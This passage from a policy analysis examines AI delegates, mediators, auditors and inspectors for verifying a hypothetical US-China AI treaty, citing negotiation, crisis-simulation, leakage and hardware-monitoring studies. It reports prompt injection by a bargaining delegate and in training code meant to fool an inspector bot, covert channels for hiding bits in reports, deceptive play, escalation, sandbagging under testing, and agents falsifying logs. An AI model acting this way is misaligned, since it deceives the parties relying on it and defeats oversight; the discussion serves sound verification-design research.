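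Both parts of the Habermas Machine were fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a model DeepMind introduced in 2022. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that the fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only prompted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later article on the system, attributes this mainly to training on people's actual preferences, and attributes most of the statements' success to the simulated election. The minimum useful capability for this kind of mediation was therefore well below the frontier in 2024 and is further below it now.

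These groups differed greatly from states negotiating a treaty. Participants had no secrets to protect and little to gain by lying, and the statements bound nobody. The system also did not check facts. It has some protection against exaggeration because it counts how people rank the statements, not how strongly they feel, and a system that adds up strength of feeling is easier to game. That protection is only partial, since China's delegate in the invented bargain could get the same result by ranking "no deal" above the full package.

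*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* raises the further difficulty that participants who talk only to the AI mediator have little chance to build trust in each other. Two governments that have to live with an agreement for ten years probably need that trust, even though British strangers discussing the voting age could do without it.

### Delegates in games and contests

The best-known AI delegate is CICERO, which researchers at Meta presented in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War and make promises that nothing forces them to keep. CICERO combined a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by present standards. It scored more than twice the human players' average over 40 anonymous online games, showing early on that a small model could bargain well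 in a narrow setting. Kenneth Payne of King's College London sees in this work both impressive negotiating ability and a troubling tendency to deceive (Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*). But Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, which treaties are meant to discourage.

Commercial bargaining is closer to the invented US-China deal, because both sides can gain. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI delegates. Every delegate negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the delegates ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

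Friendly delegates reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, they also earned more points overall, despite earning fewer per deal. Domineering delegates took more from each deal but left less for the two sides to share. This favours friendly delegates for negotiating a treaty whose failure could lead to a race, because no deal is the worst result for both sides.

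The delegate that did best at claiming value for itself cheated, in a sense, by hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. It then pressed them for better terms. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the contest. The overall winner was instructed to prepare thoroughly before making an offer and to guard its plans against such tricks. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for creating value, claiming it and leaving the other side satisfied.

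The contest used a lease dispute, which involved no national secrets, and nobody had to carry out the deals afterwards. Still, it suggests that a foreign ministry could lose more from an AI delegate that reveals the ministry's minimum terms than from one that argues badly.

### Models in simulated crises

Rival states often negotiate treaties under threat. To test how language models behave in such conditions, Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced its intended action, then privately chose an actual one from a scale running from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

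No model in any game chose any of the eight rungs of the ladder that involved conceding something. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Deadlines seemed to make some models more dangerous. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, although Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was fairly reliable when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced in most of its choices once nuclear weapons were involved.

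A delegate that never concedes anything can't negotiate a treaty. But in Payne's games one side won and a concession meant falling behind, so the games are weak evidence of how the same models would behave when offered a package that benefits both sides.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, because 25 of their 151 scenarios concern arms control. They asked eight models to advise a named state on whether to cooperate with an agreement that would limit nuclear weapons or their spread, and they asked each question five times. The table shows the two models that chose cooperation most often and the two that chose it least.

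| Model | Chose to cooperate | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 31% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 77% |

ERNIE, the most cooperative model, was also the least consistent. An official who asked it the same question twice would often have received different recommendations.

These figures probably make the models look more obstructive than they are. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the arms-control questions and allowed "none of the above", the models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a human negotiator might well have done.

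Whether the models are biased toward escalation depends on the comparison. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), though recommendations of actual use stayed below 2% for every model. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis in 2024 and found that the models could be more aggressive. Using older models would not obviously help, since most of those that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 also escalated. Restraint in a crisis also does not predict helpfulness in negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

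A mediator would have to treat both sides alike. In the arms-control scenarios, every model's answers varied with the state it was advising, though Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because states' situations differ. A model's advice can also depend on the language it uses. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. If Chinese had a similar effect, two delegations could put the same question to the same mediator and get different advice. The parties could test for these differences beforehand by running identical cases in both languages with the countries' names swapped.

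### When one side's delegate is weaker

Stronger models seem to negotiate better, other things being equal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which describes a tournament between language models and simpler bargaining programs, reports that an earlier test found a large gap in ability when language models negotiated over several issues. The Habermas Machine shows that training for the task can matter more than a newer model's general ability, at least in mediation. The MIT-led contest over chairs and leases can't show what happens when a strong model negotiates with a weak one, because every delegate used the same model.

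The standard example of a buyer and seller gives some idea of the danger. In the equilibrium with shaded bids, each side expects to gain 9/128, or about 0.07. If the seller's delegate tricks the buyer's delegate into revealing how much the buyer values the object, and can then name a final price, it will ask for slightly less than that value. Every worthwhile trade then takes place, so the total gain is higher, but the buyer gets almost none of it.

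Governments will be hard to persuade to use below-frontier AI delegates, because none will want a weaker delegate than the other side's, and each would gain by secretly sending a better one. Two governments could agree to use identical delegates, but neither could easily stop the other from secretly coaching its delegate with its best model. Nor could either easily stop the other from using that model to prepare its delegation, since states do this in private.

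The most promising role for a weaker system is as a shared mediator. Both states have to accept the mediator anyway, so they can agree on its limits at the same time, and weaker reasoning need not make it favour either side. But a stronger AI delegate may be able to fool it through prompt injection or well-judged exaggeration. The mediator would have to withstand the best delegate that either state might send, and this would become harder every year for a frozen system as delegates improve.

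## Sharing secrets through an AI intermediary

A mediator could catch some exaggeration by checking internal documents, but Beijing won't hand them over if Washington could end up reading them. The same problem returns after the two governments sign a treaty. Suppose China has to show that no job in a data centre exceeded the training limit. The logs that would settle the question also record who used the centre, how its engineers organise a training run and perhaps what the army was doing there. China needs to prove that one fact without revealing the rest of the logs. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

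The general name for this kind of arrangement is structured transparency, which means letting people use data for an agreed purpose and no other. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues divided it into five requirements in 2020. Applied to the data centre, they are:

- Input privacy: whoever processes the logs can't read or copy them.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the answer to the logs.
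- Input verification: the logs are genuine and complete.
- Output verification: the answer really came from the agreed procedure.
- Flow governance: neither government can change the rules alone.

A system can meet some of these requirements and still be useless. If China fed forged logs into a perfectly sealed machine, the machine would protect China's secrets but give the United States misleading results.

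### How an AI auditor would work

The design sketches that proposed AI delegates and a neutral mediator also describe an AI auditor for this job. In the data centre example, it would work as follows:

1. The two governments agree on the questions, such as "Did any job between January and March use more than 10^24 FLOP?"
2. The auditor gets access to China's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
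3. It writes a report that answers the questions. The report also states how good its access was and whether it met any attempt to distort its conclusions.
4. Both governments receive the report.
5. The system deletes the data.

An auditor that reports only whether a single compliance claim holds is an AI inspector.

The statement on data quality matters because China controls what the auditor sees. China could leave out one building's logs, or build a convincing fake of the whole record system. The sketches suggest starting with a prototype that tries to tell whether it is in a real or a fake environment. But the statement can also reveal sensitive information. If the auditor reports that it was refused the records of Hall 4, for example, the United States learns which building to watch by satellite.

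The auditor's main advantage over a person is that it can delete what it has seen. This only helps if China can confirm that nobody kept a copy, which depends on where the auditor runs and who controls the machine. If it runs in China, the data never has to leave the country, but the United States then needs proof that China hasn't altered the program. The sketches call such auditors one of the harder coordination technologies to build, because the most useful versions must be very reliable. They suggest starting with easier work, such as checking that a company in a lawsuit withheld only the documents it was entitled to withhold.

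### What each method can prove

An AI auditor competes with older ways of checking secret data, and would probably have to rely on some of them.

| Method | What it can show | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | Whatever an expert can see and judge, including things nobody planned for | The inspectors' skill and discretion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an exactly specified calculation on hidden data gave a certain result | The cryptography, and the source of the hidden data |
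| Trusted execution environment | That a particular program is running on hidden data | The chip's maker, its physical protection, and the program |
| AI model as intermediary | An answer to a question that needs judgement | The model's competence and discretion, and whatever confines it |

Human inspectors are flexible, but they usually work for the other side. *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements and finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. An American inspector walking through a Chinese data centre would also see how it is wired.

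A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites existing proofs that a language model produced a given output and that a developer trained a model as claimed. Other proofs cover audits of private models and training data, if the audit can be written as an ordinary computation. Checking that no job exceeded 10^24 FLOP meets that condition because it is arithmetic on the logs, but checking that nobody disguised a training run as something else may not, because somebody has to judge what the records mean.

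Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method works in general when a check relies on an outside judgement or measurement. Their argument uses a table of random zeros and ones with 2^*m* rows and *m* columns. The prover claims that at least one row is all zeros, and the secret is which row. A checker can look up any entry, but only by naming its row. A cheat could pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. Unless the checker looks in that row, it sees the same conversation as it would with an honest prover and can't catch the cheat, however much time it has, but a checker that does look there has learned the secret.

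The table resembles a treaty problem in which an outside expert can't tell whether training code hides something without reading it, so a rival who consults the expert directly must also have the code. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every such check, though particular checks may still be possible.

Chiesa and colleagues also show a way round their own result. If the expert, laboratory or device cryptographically signs each answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that genuine signed answers support the claim, so the rival learns only that the claim holds. The signer still sees the secret, and both sides have to trust it to sign only genuine answers. If the outside source is an AI model, trusted hardware could run it and sign its output. An AI inspector could then make the judgement that a proof can't, and the proof would hide everything except the conclusion.

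That hardware would be a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. It uses remote attestation to show outsiders which program it is running. As Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a built-in key. The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This identifies the program, but somebody still has to check that the program doesn't send the protected data out over the network. China also might not accept an American chip maker's signature. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a design that aims to avoid needing any chip that both sides trust.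 Until zero-knowledge proofs become practical, the design repeats calculations on separate machines and cross-checks the results.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a machine learning model could act as the trusted third party where cryptography is impractical, either because the computation is too large or because nobody can specify it exactly. The model would run in what they call a "trusted capable model environment", which limits what goes in and out, controls where information flows and keeps nothing between uses. The parties would have to trust how the model behaves instead of relying on a mathematical guarantee. The model would also have to be good enough to handle what cryptography can't, which is a reason against using a weak one.

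### Secrets that disappear if talks fail

In 2025, Matthew Stephenson and colleagues proposed "NDAI" agreements, a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), in which AI agents operate inside trusted execution environments. Their first example is an inventor who wants to sell an idea. The investor won't pay without knowing the idea, but can use it for free once the inventor explains it. So the inventor says little, and the sale may fall through.

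In an NDAI agreement, an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a protected environment, where the inventor's agent can explain the idea in full. If the agents reach a deal, only the deal leaves the environment. If they don't, the program deletes the conversation. Because the investor cannot take the idea without paying, full disclosure becomes the inventor's best strategy.

Two governments might use the same arrangement before signing a treaty. China's agent could reveal how far a secret training programme had got, and the American agent could take that into account in its offer. If the agents failed to agree, neither government would learn what the other's agent had said, though each would still learn something about the other's position from the failure. A government that has agreed to terms may also want to know why they were the best available, and the arrangement would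 hide much of the explanation.

The agents also have to conclude that the room is secure, and a language model can base that conclusion only on its input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models responded to different kinds of evidence, using 2,000 runs. Each model played a seller answering a buyer's questions about one of ten inventions. In some runs, it was told that it was not in a protected environment, and in others that it was. In the rest, it was told that it was in a protected environment and could run a check, which then either passed or failed. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1.

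| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No protected environment | 0.30 |
| Protected environment | 0.45 |
| Protected environment, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| Protected environment, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had when simply told that the environment was safe, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. The unsupported claim alone raised average disclosure by about half, so a rival could get some models to disclose more by lying about the environment's safety.

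No model ran in a protected environment, and the checks were simulated. Bottazzi and Park also assume that a model that discloses more feels safer, though the disclosure may have had other causes. Still, the results are a reason not to let an agent decide for itself when to reveal a state secret. Ordinary software could instead check the attestation and release the documents to the agent only if the check passed.

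### Counting what gets out

The report has to leave the environment, however well the environment protects the data inside it. People can measure in bits how much information a report can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A report with *n* possible forms can carry at most log2(*n*) bits.

Suppose the auditor answers 20 questions with "yes" or "no", and nothing else about the report can vary, including its timing and layout. There are 2^20 possible reports, or about a million, so the report carries at most 20 bits of information, regardless of the auditor's abilities or goals.

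If the AI instead writes 1,000 words, and has eight equally readable choices for each word (a cautious assumption), there are 8^1,000, or 2^3,000, possible reports. The text can therefore carry 3,000 bits on top of its apparent meaning, enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. A reader who didn't know the code would see only an ordinary report.

Even a report of only twenty bits can reveal a damaging secret. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could narrow the location of a secret facility to about one millionth of that area, or nine square kilometres. Limiting the size of a report is therefore not enough, and both governments also need to approve every question.

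The best questions are those a complying state would always answer the same way, because an expected answer carries little information. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of being "pass", it carries about 0.08 bits on average, so an honest report of 20 answers carries about 1.6 bits. A rogue auditor could still use all 20 bits to send a secret, but it would typically have to report about ten false failures, which China would notice and contest.

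If the auditor can also answer "I could not tell", each question has three possible answers and the limit rises to nearly 32 bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers every month for ten years come to 2,400 bits, almost as many as the long report. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even accurate transcripts of debates between AI systems can reveal a great deal over time, and that breaking off a conversation also reveals something. It suggests shorter exchanges, less precise reporting and restricted access to transcripts, though each could also affect whether the checker reaches the right answer.

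Treaty designers could therefore cap the number of bits the auditor may reveal about each inspected site over the life of the agreement. The auditor would choose from a fixed set of answers, and a simple program outside the model would send them at fixed times in a fixed format. But a "fail" with no further detail may not persuade a government to accuse its rival, and it won't show whether the auditor made a mistake. The parties could send human inspectors after a "fail", so that sites would reveal more only in the rare cases that need it.

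In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls the broader requirement filterability. Monitoring should separate the compliance claim from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He doesn't say what the tasks were or how much leakage fell, and he cautions that the work does not show that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state. A bit budget also doesn't account for what a rival could learn by combining the answers with satellite images, power use and hiring records.

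Shiina and colleagues built a system that would help the inspected state. Before any user data leaves their protected environment, it writes the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log that the user can read and nobody can secretly alter. In a test with AI agents that made frequent calls to outside services, this slowed tasks by less than 0.5%. But they assume that the company running the service won't use hidden codes, because users might find out and stop trusting it. A rival intelligence agency wouldn't have that reason to avoid them. China could read a copy of the 1,000-word report in the log and still not know what the 3,000 bits meant.

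### Leaks that nobody intended

The 3,000-bit calculation assumes that someone is trying to hide a message. Experiments in 2026 showed that language models also reveal secrets even when instructed not to.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. Another model, or another copy of the same one, then read two stories and guessed which went with a particular word. The secret word never appeared in a story, but the reading models matched it to the right story 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

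Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word did not solve the problem. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about an impatient man who hurled a plate at the wall and drove far too fast. Readers then chose the correct story only 25% of the time, so anyone who knew about this pattern could pick the other story and be right 75% of the time. The stronger instruction did make it much harder for readers to name the word outright. They succeeded in 2 of 210 attempts instead of 45.

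The format made a large difference to how much leaked. Short jokes leaked nothing detectable, largely because the models wrote the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Five-paragraph essays, which were nearly as long as the stories, leaked clearly in only one of five models. An auditor's report should therefore use the same wording every time, except where the answer changes.

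Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for leaks that a human reader could not see. They gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, then asked for harmless things such as a list of random numbers. All eight refused every direct request for the secret. The researchers then trained a small model on the outputs for known secrets and used it to guess unknown secrets from new outputs.

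The attack recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A random two-digit number holds 6.64 bits, and Gemini's answers reduced the small model's uncertainty to about 0.5 bits. With four digits, the attack recovered the whole number from Opus in 82% of cases when each new request built on the digits already found, compared with 44% when the requests were fixed. Adapting the requests did not help against Gemini, but the result for Opus is a reason to settle an auditor's questions in advance. These are the best results over many prompts and methods, so a typical conversation would leak less. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the numbers.

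The models probably revealed the secret number by avoiding it too consistently. A model told to protect 42 leaves it out when writing lists of random numbers, and after enough lists the omission becomes noticeable. On Opus, a long and emphatic confidentiality policy raised the share of digits recovered to 64%, while a one-line request to keep the number private kept recovery no better than chance. Pasting a treaty annex full of strict secrecy clauses into an AI auditor's instructions might therefore make it more likely to leak secrets.

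Someone checking the report for leaks would probably miss this kind. In a further test, Fairoze and colleagues tried to tell from Opus's ordinary answers whether its input had included particular facts about a user. Their trained model's correct detection rate was 32 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, compared with 6 points for a model that only looked for explicit mentions. The test covered a single user's profile.

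The attack requires unlimited practice with the same model and knowledge of the secret's length. A state could easily have both under a treaty. The United States would insist on studying the auditor before accepting its reports, and would know what kinds of figures a training log contains.

Testing can't rule out leaks either. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one question that makes a model leak from certifying that no question in an agreed set leaks beyond a stated limit. A search can find such a question, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. With 20 fixed answers, the limit can be certified by counting the possible reports, without anyone having to understand the model.

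### Would a weaker model leak less?

There is some evidence that less capable models leak less. In Holtzman and West's experiment, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable, while one with 70 billion leaked in 84% of comparisons. Leakage also rose in Google's Gemma models, from 59% with 4 billion parameters to over 80% with 12 billion. But models usually read their own stories in this experiment, and better readers found more. Opus correctly matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories, while DeepSeek matched 78% of its own. If the small models also judged their own stories, they may have missed some leaks that a rival state could find by using the best reader it had.

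Fairoze and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but their evidence across the eight models is thin. Models ranked higher on a public leaderboard tended to produce less varied digits, a sign of the behaviour behind the leaks, but the correlation is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is left out. Of the small models, GPT-5.4 nano was one of the two least leaky and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the leaky ones, so size alone would be a bad way to choose an auditor.

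Some older models have a different weakness. In Bottazzi and Park's test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older than most of the others, became the most secretive after a successful security check. Grok 3, also fairly old, responded correctly. Governments would have to test the specific model they planned to use, and test it again after any change to its instructions.

Leakage seems to depend more on the format of the report than on the strength of the model. The same frontier models that leaked information in stories leaked none in short jokes, and a limit of 20 bits applies equally to a weak model and a strong one. With such a limit, leakage is little reason to prefer a weaker auditor, and the governments could choose a stronger one if the weaker one made too many mistakes. However, the limit doesn't make the answers more accurate. An auditor can wrongly report "pass" while revealing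 almost nothing, and 20 short answers give the other government little evidence of the error.

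## Checking whether states keep their commitments

An AI inspector's "pass" is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and the kind of evidence depends on what the two states have promised. A treaty on dangerous AI might contain five kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | Main evidence | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay where the state declared them | Sales records, site visits, cameras, signals from the chips | Little, though image classifiers could save labour |
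| No training run exceeds the limit | Logs, repeated calculations, power and network readings | A narrow classifier for power readings, perhaps a language model for code |
| Model evaluations are honest | A match between the tested and the deployed model, and the test results | None for the match, but flexible tests may need a general model |
| Deployed models follow agreed rules | A record of where every copy runs, and of what goes in and out | A content classifier, because people can't read it all |
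| AI systems do only limited AI research on their own | Code, agents' logs, staff messages, use of computing power | Often considerable, because most of the evidence is text that needs judgement |

### From counting chips to judging research

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors could start almost immediately to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could send signed replies from somewhere else.

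Neither method needs AI. People can compare the counts with sales records. This is easier because one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. AI could review the camera footage, but that would only save labour.

The size of training runs is harder to check. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from use. A data centre could log every job, and a verifier could rerun a random sample on hardware that both states trust and check whether the results match. If a state had disguised a forbidden run as 1% of its logged jobs, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them.

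Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. When many groups train one model together, they have to repeatedly exchange adjustments to all its weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, one exchange takes about 16 seconds over a fast link of 400 gigabits per second. Over a link of one megabit per second, it takes 75 days. Even if engineers compressed each adjustment to a single bit, it would take nearly five days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The slow link could still carry tens of thousands of words a second, easily enough to answer users. Inspectors could check the limit by looking at the networking equipment. The limit's main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models over poorer connections.

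A reliable evaluation requires proof that the tested model is the one in use, which a computer can provide by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. It also has to measure what the model can really do, even though the developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the model's performance. The UN board considers current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings too weak to prove anything about them to outsiders, so the evaluator has to test behaviour.

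A verifier of deployment rules has to know where every copy of a model is running and confirm that each one follows the rules. Keeping the weights inside a few monitored data centres would let the verifier locate every copy. A small classifier could then check each copy's inputs and outputs and report only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart think this could cost less than a tenth as much as running the model itself. They add that a classifier could more easily enforce a ban on all questions about cybersecurity than a ban on only those that serve offensive operations.

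The wording of a limit on automated research also affects how much AI a verifier needs. If a treaty capped the hours an AI agent could work without human approval, a simple program could check the timestamps. If it banned AI-led research into more capable models, somebody would have to read the agent's work and decide what it was for. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for rapid growth in AI capability.

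### What a power reading can reveal

The pattern of a chip's electricity use depends on the work it is doing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 chip, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five programs unrelated to AI. A classifier could identify with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something else, even for models left out of the classifier's training data.

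*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training runs. Across nine types of chip, the classifier recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. It did worse on some ways of disguising training that were missing from its training data.

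Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work so that it would flag anything else, without anyone having to predict how training might be disguised. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test whether an operator could beat the detector by adjusting the disguises.

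Even that false alarm rate could overwhelm inspectors at a large site. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. This estimate is rough because the rate is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could probably ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run would use thousands of chips at once and should set off many monitors together.

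One test produced a more worrying failure. The detector's training data left out some of the permitted work, but the separate recordings used to set its alarm threshold included part of the omitted work. The threshold ended up so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Kimpson exposed the problem by testing the detector on work known to be training. The faulty detector flagged 0.17% of it, while the working one flagged all of it. A treaty should therefore let inspectors run their own training jobs to test the monitors. It would also have to stop the inspected state from corrupting the original recordings.

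All three detectors are collections of simple decision trees. They can't plan, write or persuade, so a system can be useful for this task while being far less capable than a dangerous one. However, a power reading can't show what a training run was for or whether an AI agent planned it. Language models may be useful for examining the code, logs and messages that contain that evidence.

### A jointly built evaluator

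Scher and Thiergart's main example of a more capable inspector is an "evaluations bot", which two countries would design together to test each other's models. A thorough evaluation may involve repeated experiments and some retraining, both of which require access to the model's weights. A foreign expert with that access might copy them. If China were the inspected state, the bot could work like this:

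1. The two states build the bot together, so each can look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).
2. China loads its model into a data centre that both sides consider secure, and a computer confirms that it matches the deployed model.
3. The bot tests the model, changing its questions in response to the answers and retraining copies where necessary.
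4. Only the agreed result leaves the data centre.

They also describe using a model to read a developer's training code and report only whether it complied with the agreement. This would complement rerunning a sample of training jobs, which can show that the developer ran the code it declared but not whether that code is harmless. Without the reruns, China could submit harmless code for review and run something else.

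In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart rated all uses of AI to process sensitive data and reveal only a harmless result as having medium feasibility after one to four years of research, or between late 2025 and late 2028. The approach would be viable only if the AI systems were competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries.

A below-frontier bot may struggle if it has to bring out abilities in a model stronger than itself. This should be easier when a simple program can score the result. To test hacking, for example, evaluators could hide a file on a practice network and check whether the model retrieves it. The bot would mainly have to keep trying different prompts and tools. Tests of deception or persuasion have no automatic score, so a weaker bot could more easily misjudge the result. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, adds that AI capabilities are still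 outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in China, points out that models change rapidly and may behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them. Dong concludes that a one-off certificate would not be enough and that verification has to be continuous and jointly designed. A jointly built bot would therefore have to check the model again after every significant update.

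Scher and Thiergart warn that a bot capable enough for some of these tasks may not be trustworthy, but they do not say how capable it would have to be.

The bot needs to resist adversaries because it reads material that the inspected state has prepared. Scher and Thiergart say that models need better protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its rules. Prompt injection is also a danger, since a comment hidden in training code might instruct the bot to report "pass". A power classifier is less exposed because it receives only numbers, though an operator can still try to manipulate them.

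### AI agents inside the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes whole-lab inspection, with people in charge and AI assisting them. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also question staff and examine equipment.

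Companies already collect much of this material. According to AI Frontiers, most record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Nobody could read it all, so inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside systems they trust, to search the records for possible violations. A person would then review the results.

To check limits on automated research, inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out whether each is meant to make models more capable. They could also restrict how long agents work alone and prevent them from starting training runs. The AI agents would narrow the search, and the inspectors could then talk to the engineers who ran any suspicious job, which a sealed AI inspector couldn't do.

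The drawback is that the other country's inspectors would see many trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of them through hacking, bribery and ordinary staff turnover. This may be true of research ideas, but a government that suspects some theft could still refuse to give its rival permanent, lawful access to everything, especially if its military uses the same models.

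Using the company's own agents also gives the inspected state an opportunity to interfere. Even if it doesn't, the AI agents under inspection might falsify their own logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did. Inspectors would want to compare the logs with records those agents can't edit, such as power readings from an external sensor.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose an AI inspector checks 10 million log entries, 20 of which record violations. It flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of the other entries. It finds 18 violations but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 560 marks a real violation.

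These rates are only illustrative. The 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured on hardware readings would produce about 306,000 false alarms.

The inspector could pass each flagged entry to a second stage and alert people only if both stages agree. Here is what that would change, on average, if a person needed 15 minutes to review each remaining flag:

| Arrangement | Violations found | False alarms | Hours of human review |
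|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 18 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Two independent stages, equally accurate | 16.2 | 10 | 7 |
| Two stages, but half the false alarms fool both | 16.2 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| One stage with a stricter threshold | 6 | 100 | 27 |

With one stage, the review would take one person more than a year. Adding a second, independent stage reduces that to less than a day, but the process then misses about two more violations. The second stage also benefits the inspected state, because fewer false alarms mean that foreign reviewers see fewer of its innocent log entries.

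The saving depends almost entirely on whether the two stages make different mistakes. Two copies of one model reading the same log would probably misunderstand the same unusual but legal job. Using a model from another developer for the second stage might help, but giving that stage different evidence would help more. For example, a language model could flag a suspicious log entry, and a classifier could then use the chips' power draw to check whether they had been training at that time.

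Waiting for several signals from the same instrument helps less. Kimpson's detector raises an alarm only when three of five successive time windows look suspicious, but each window overlaps the next by four seconds, so a brief anomaly can affect all five.

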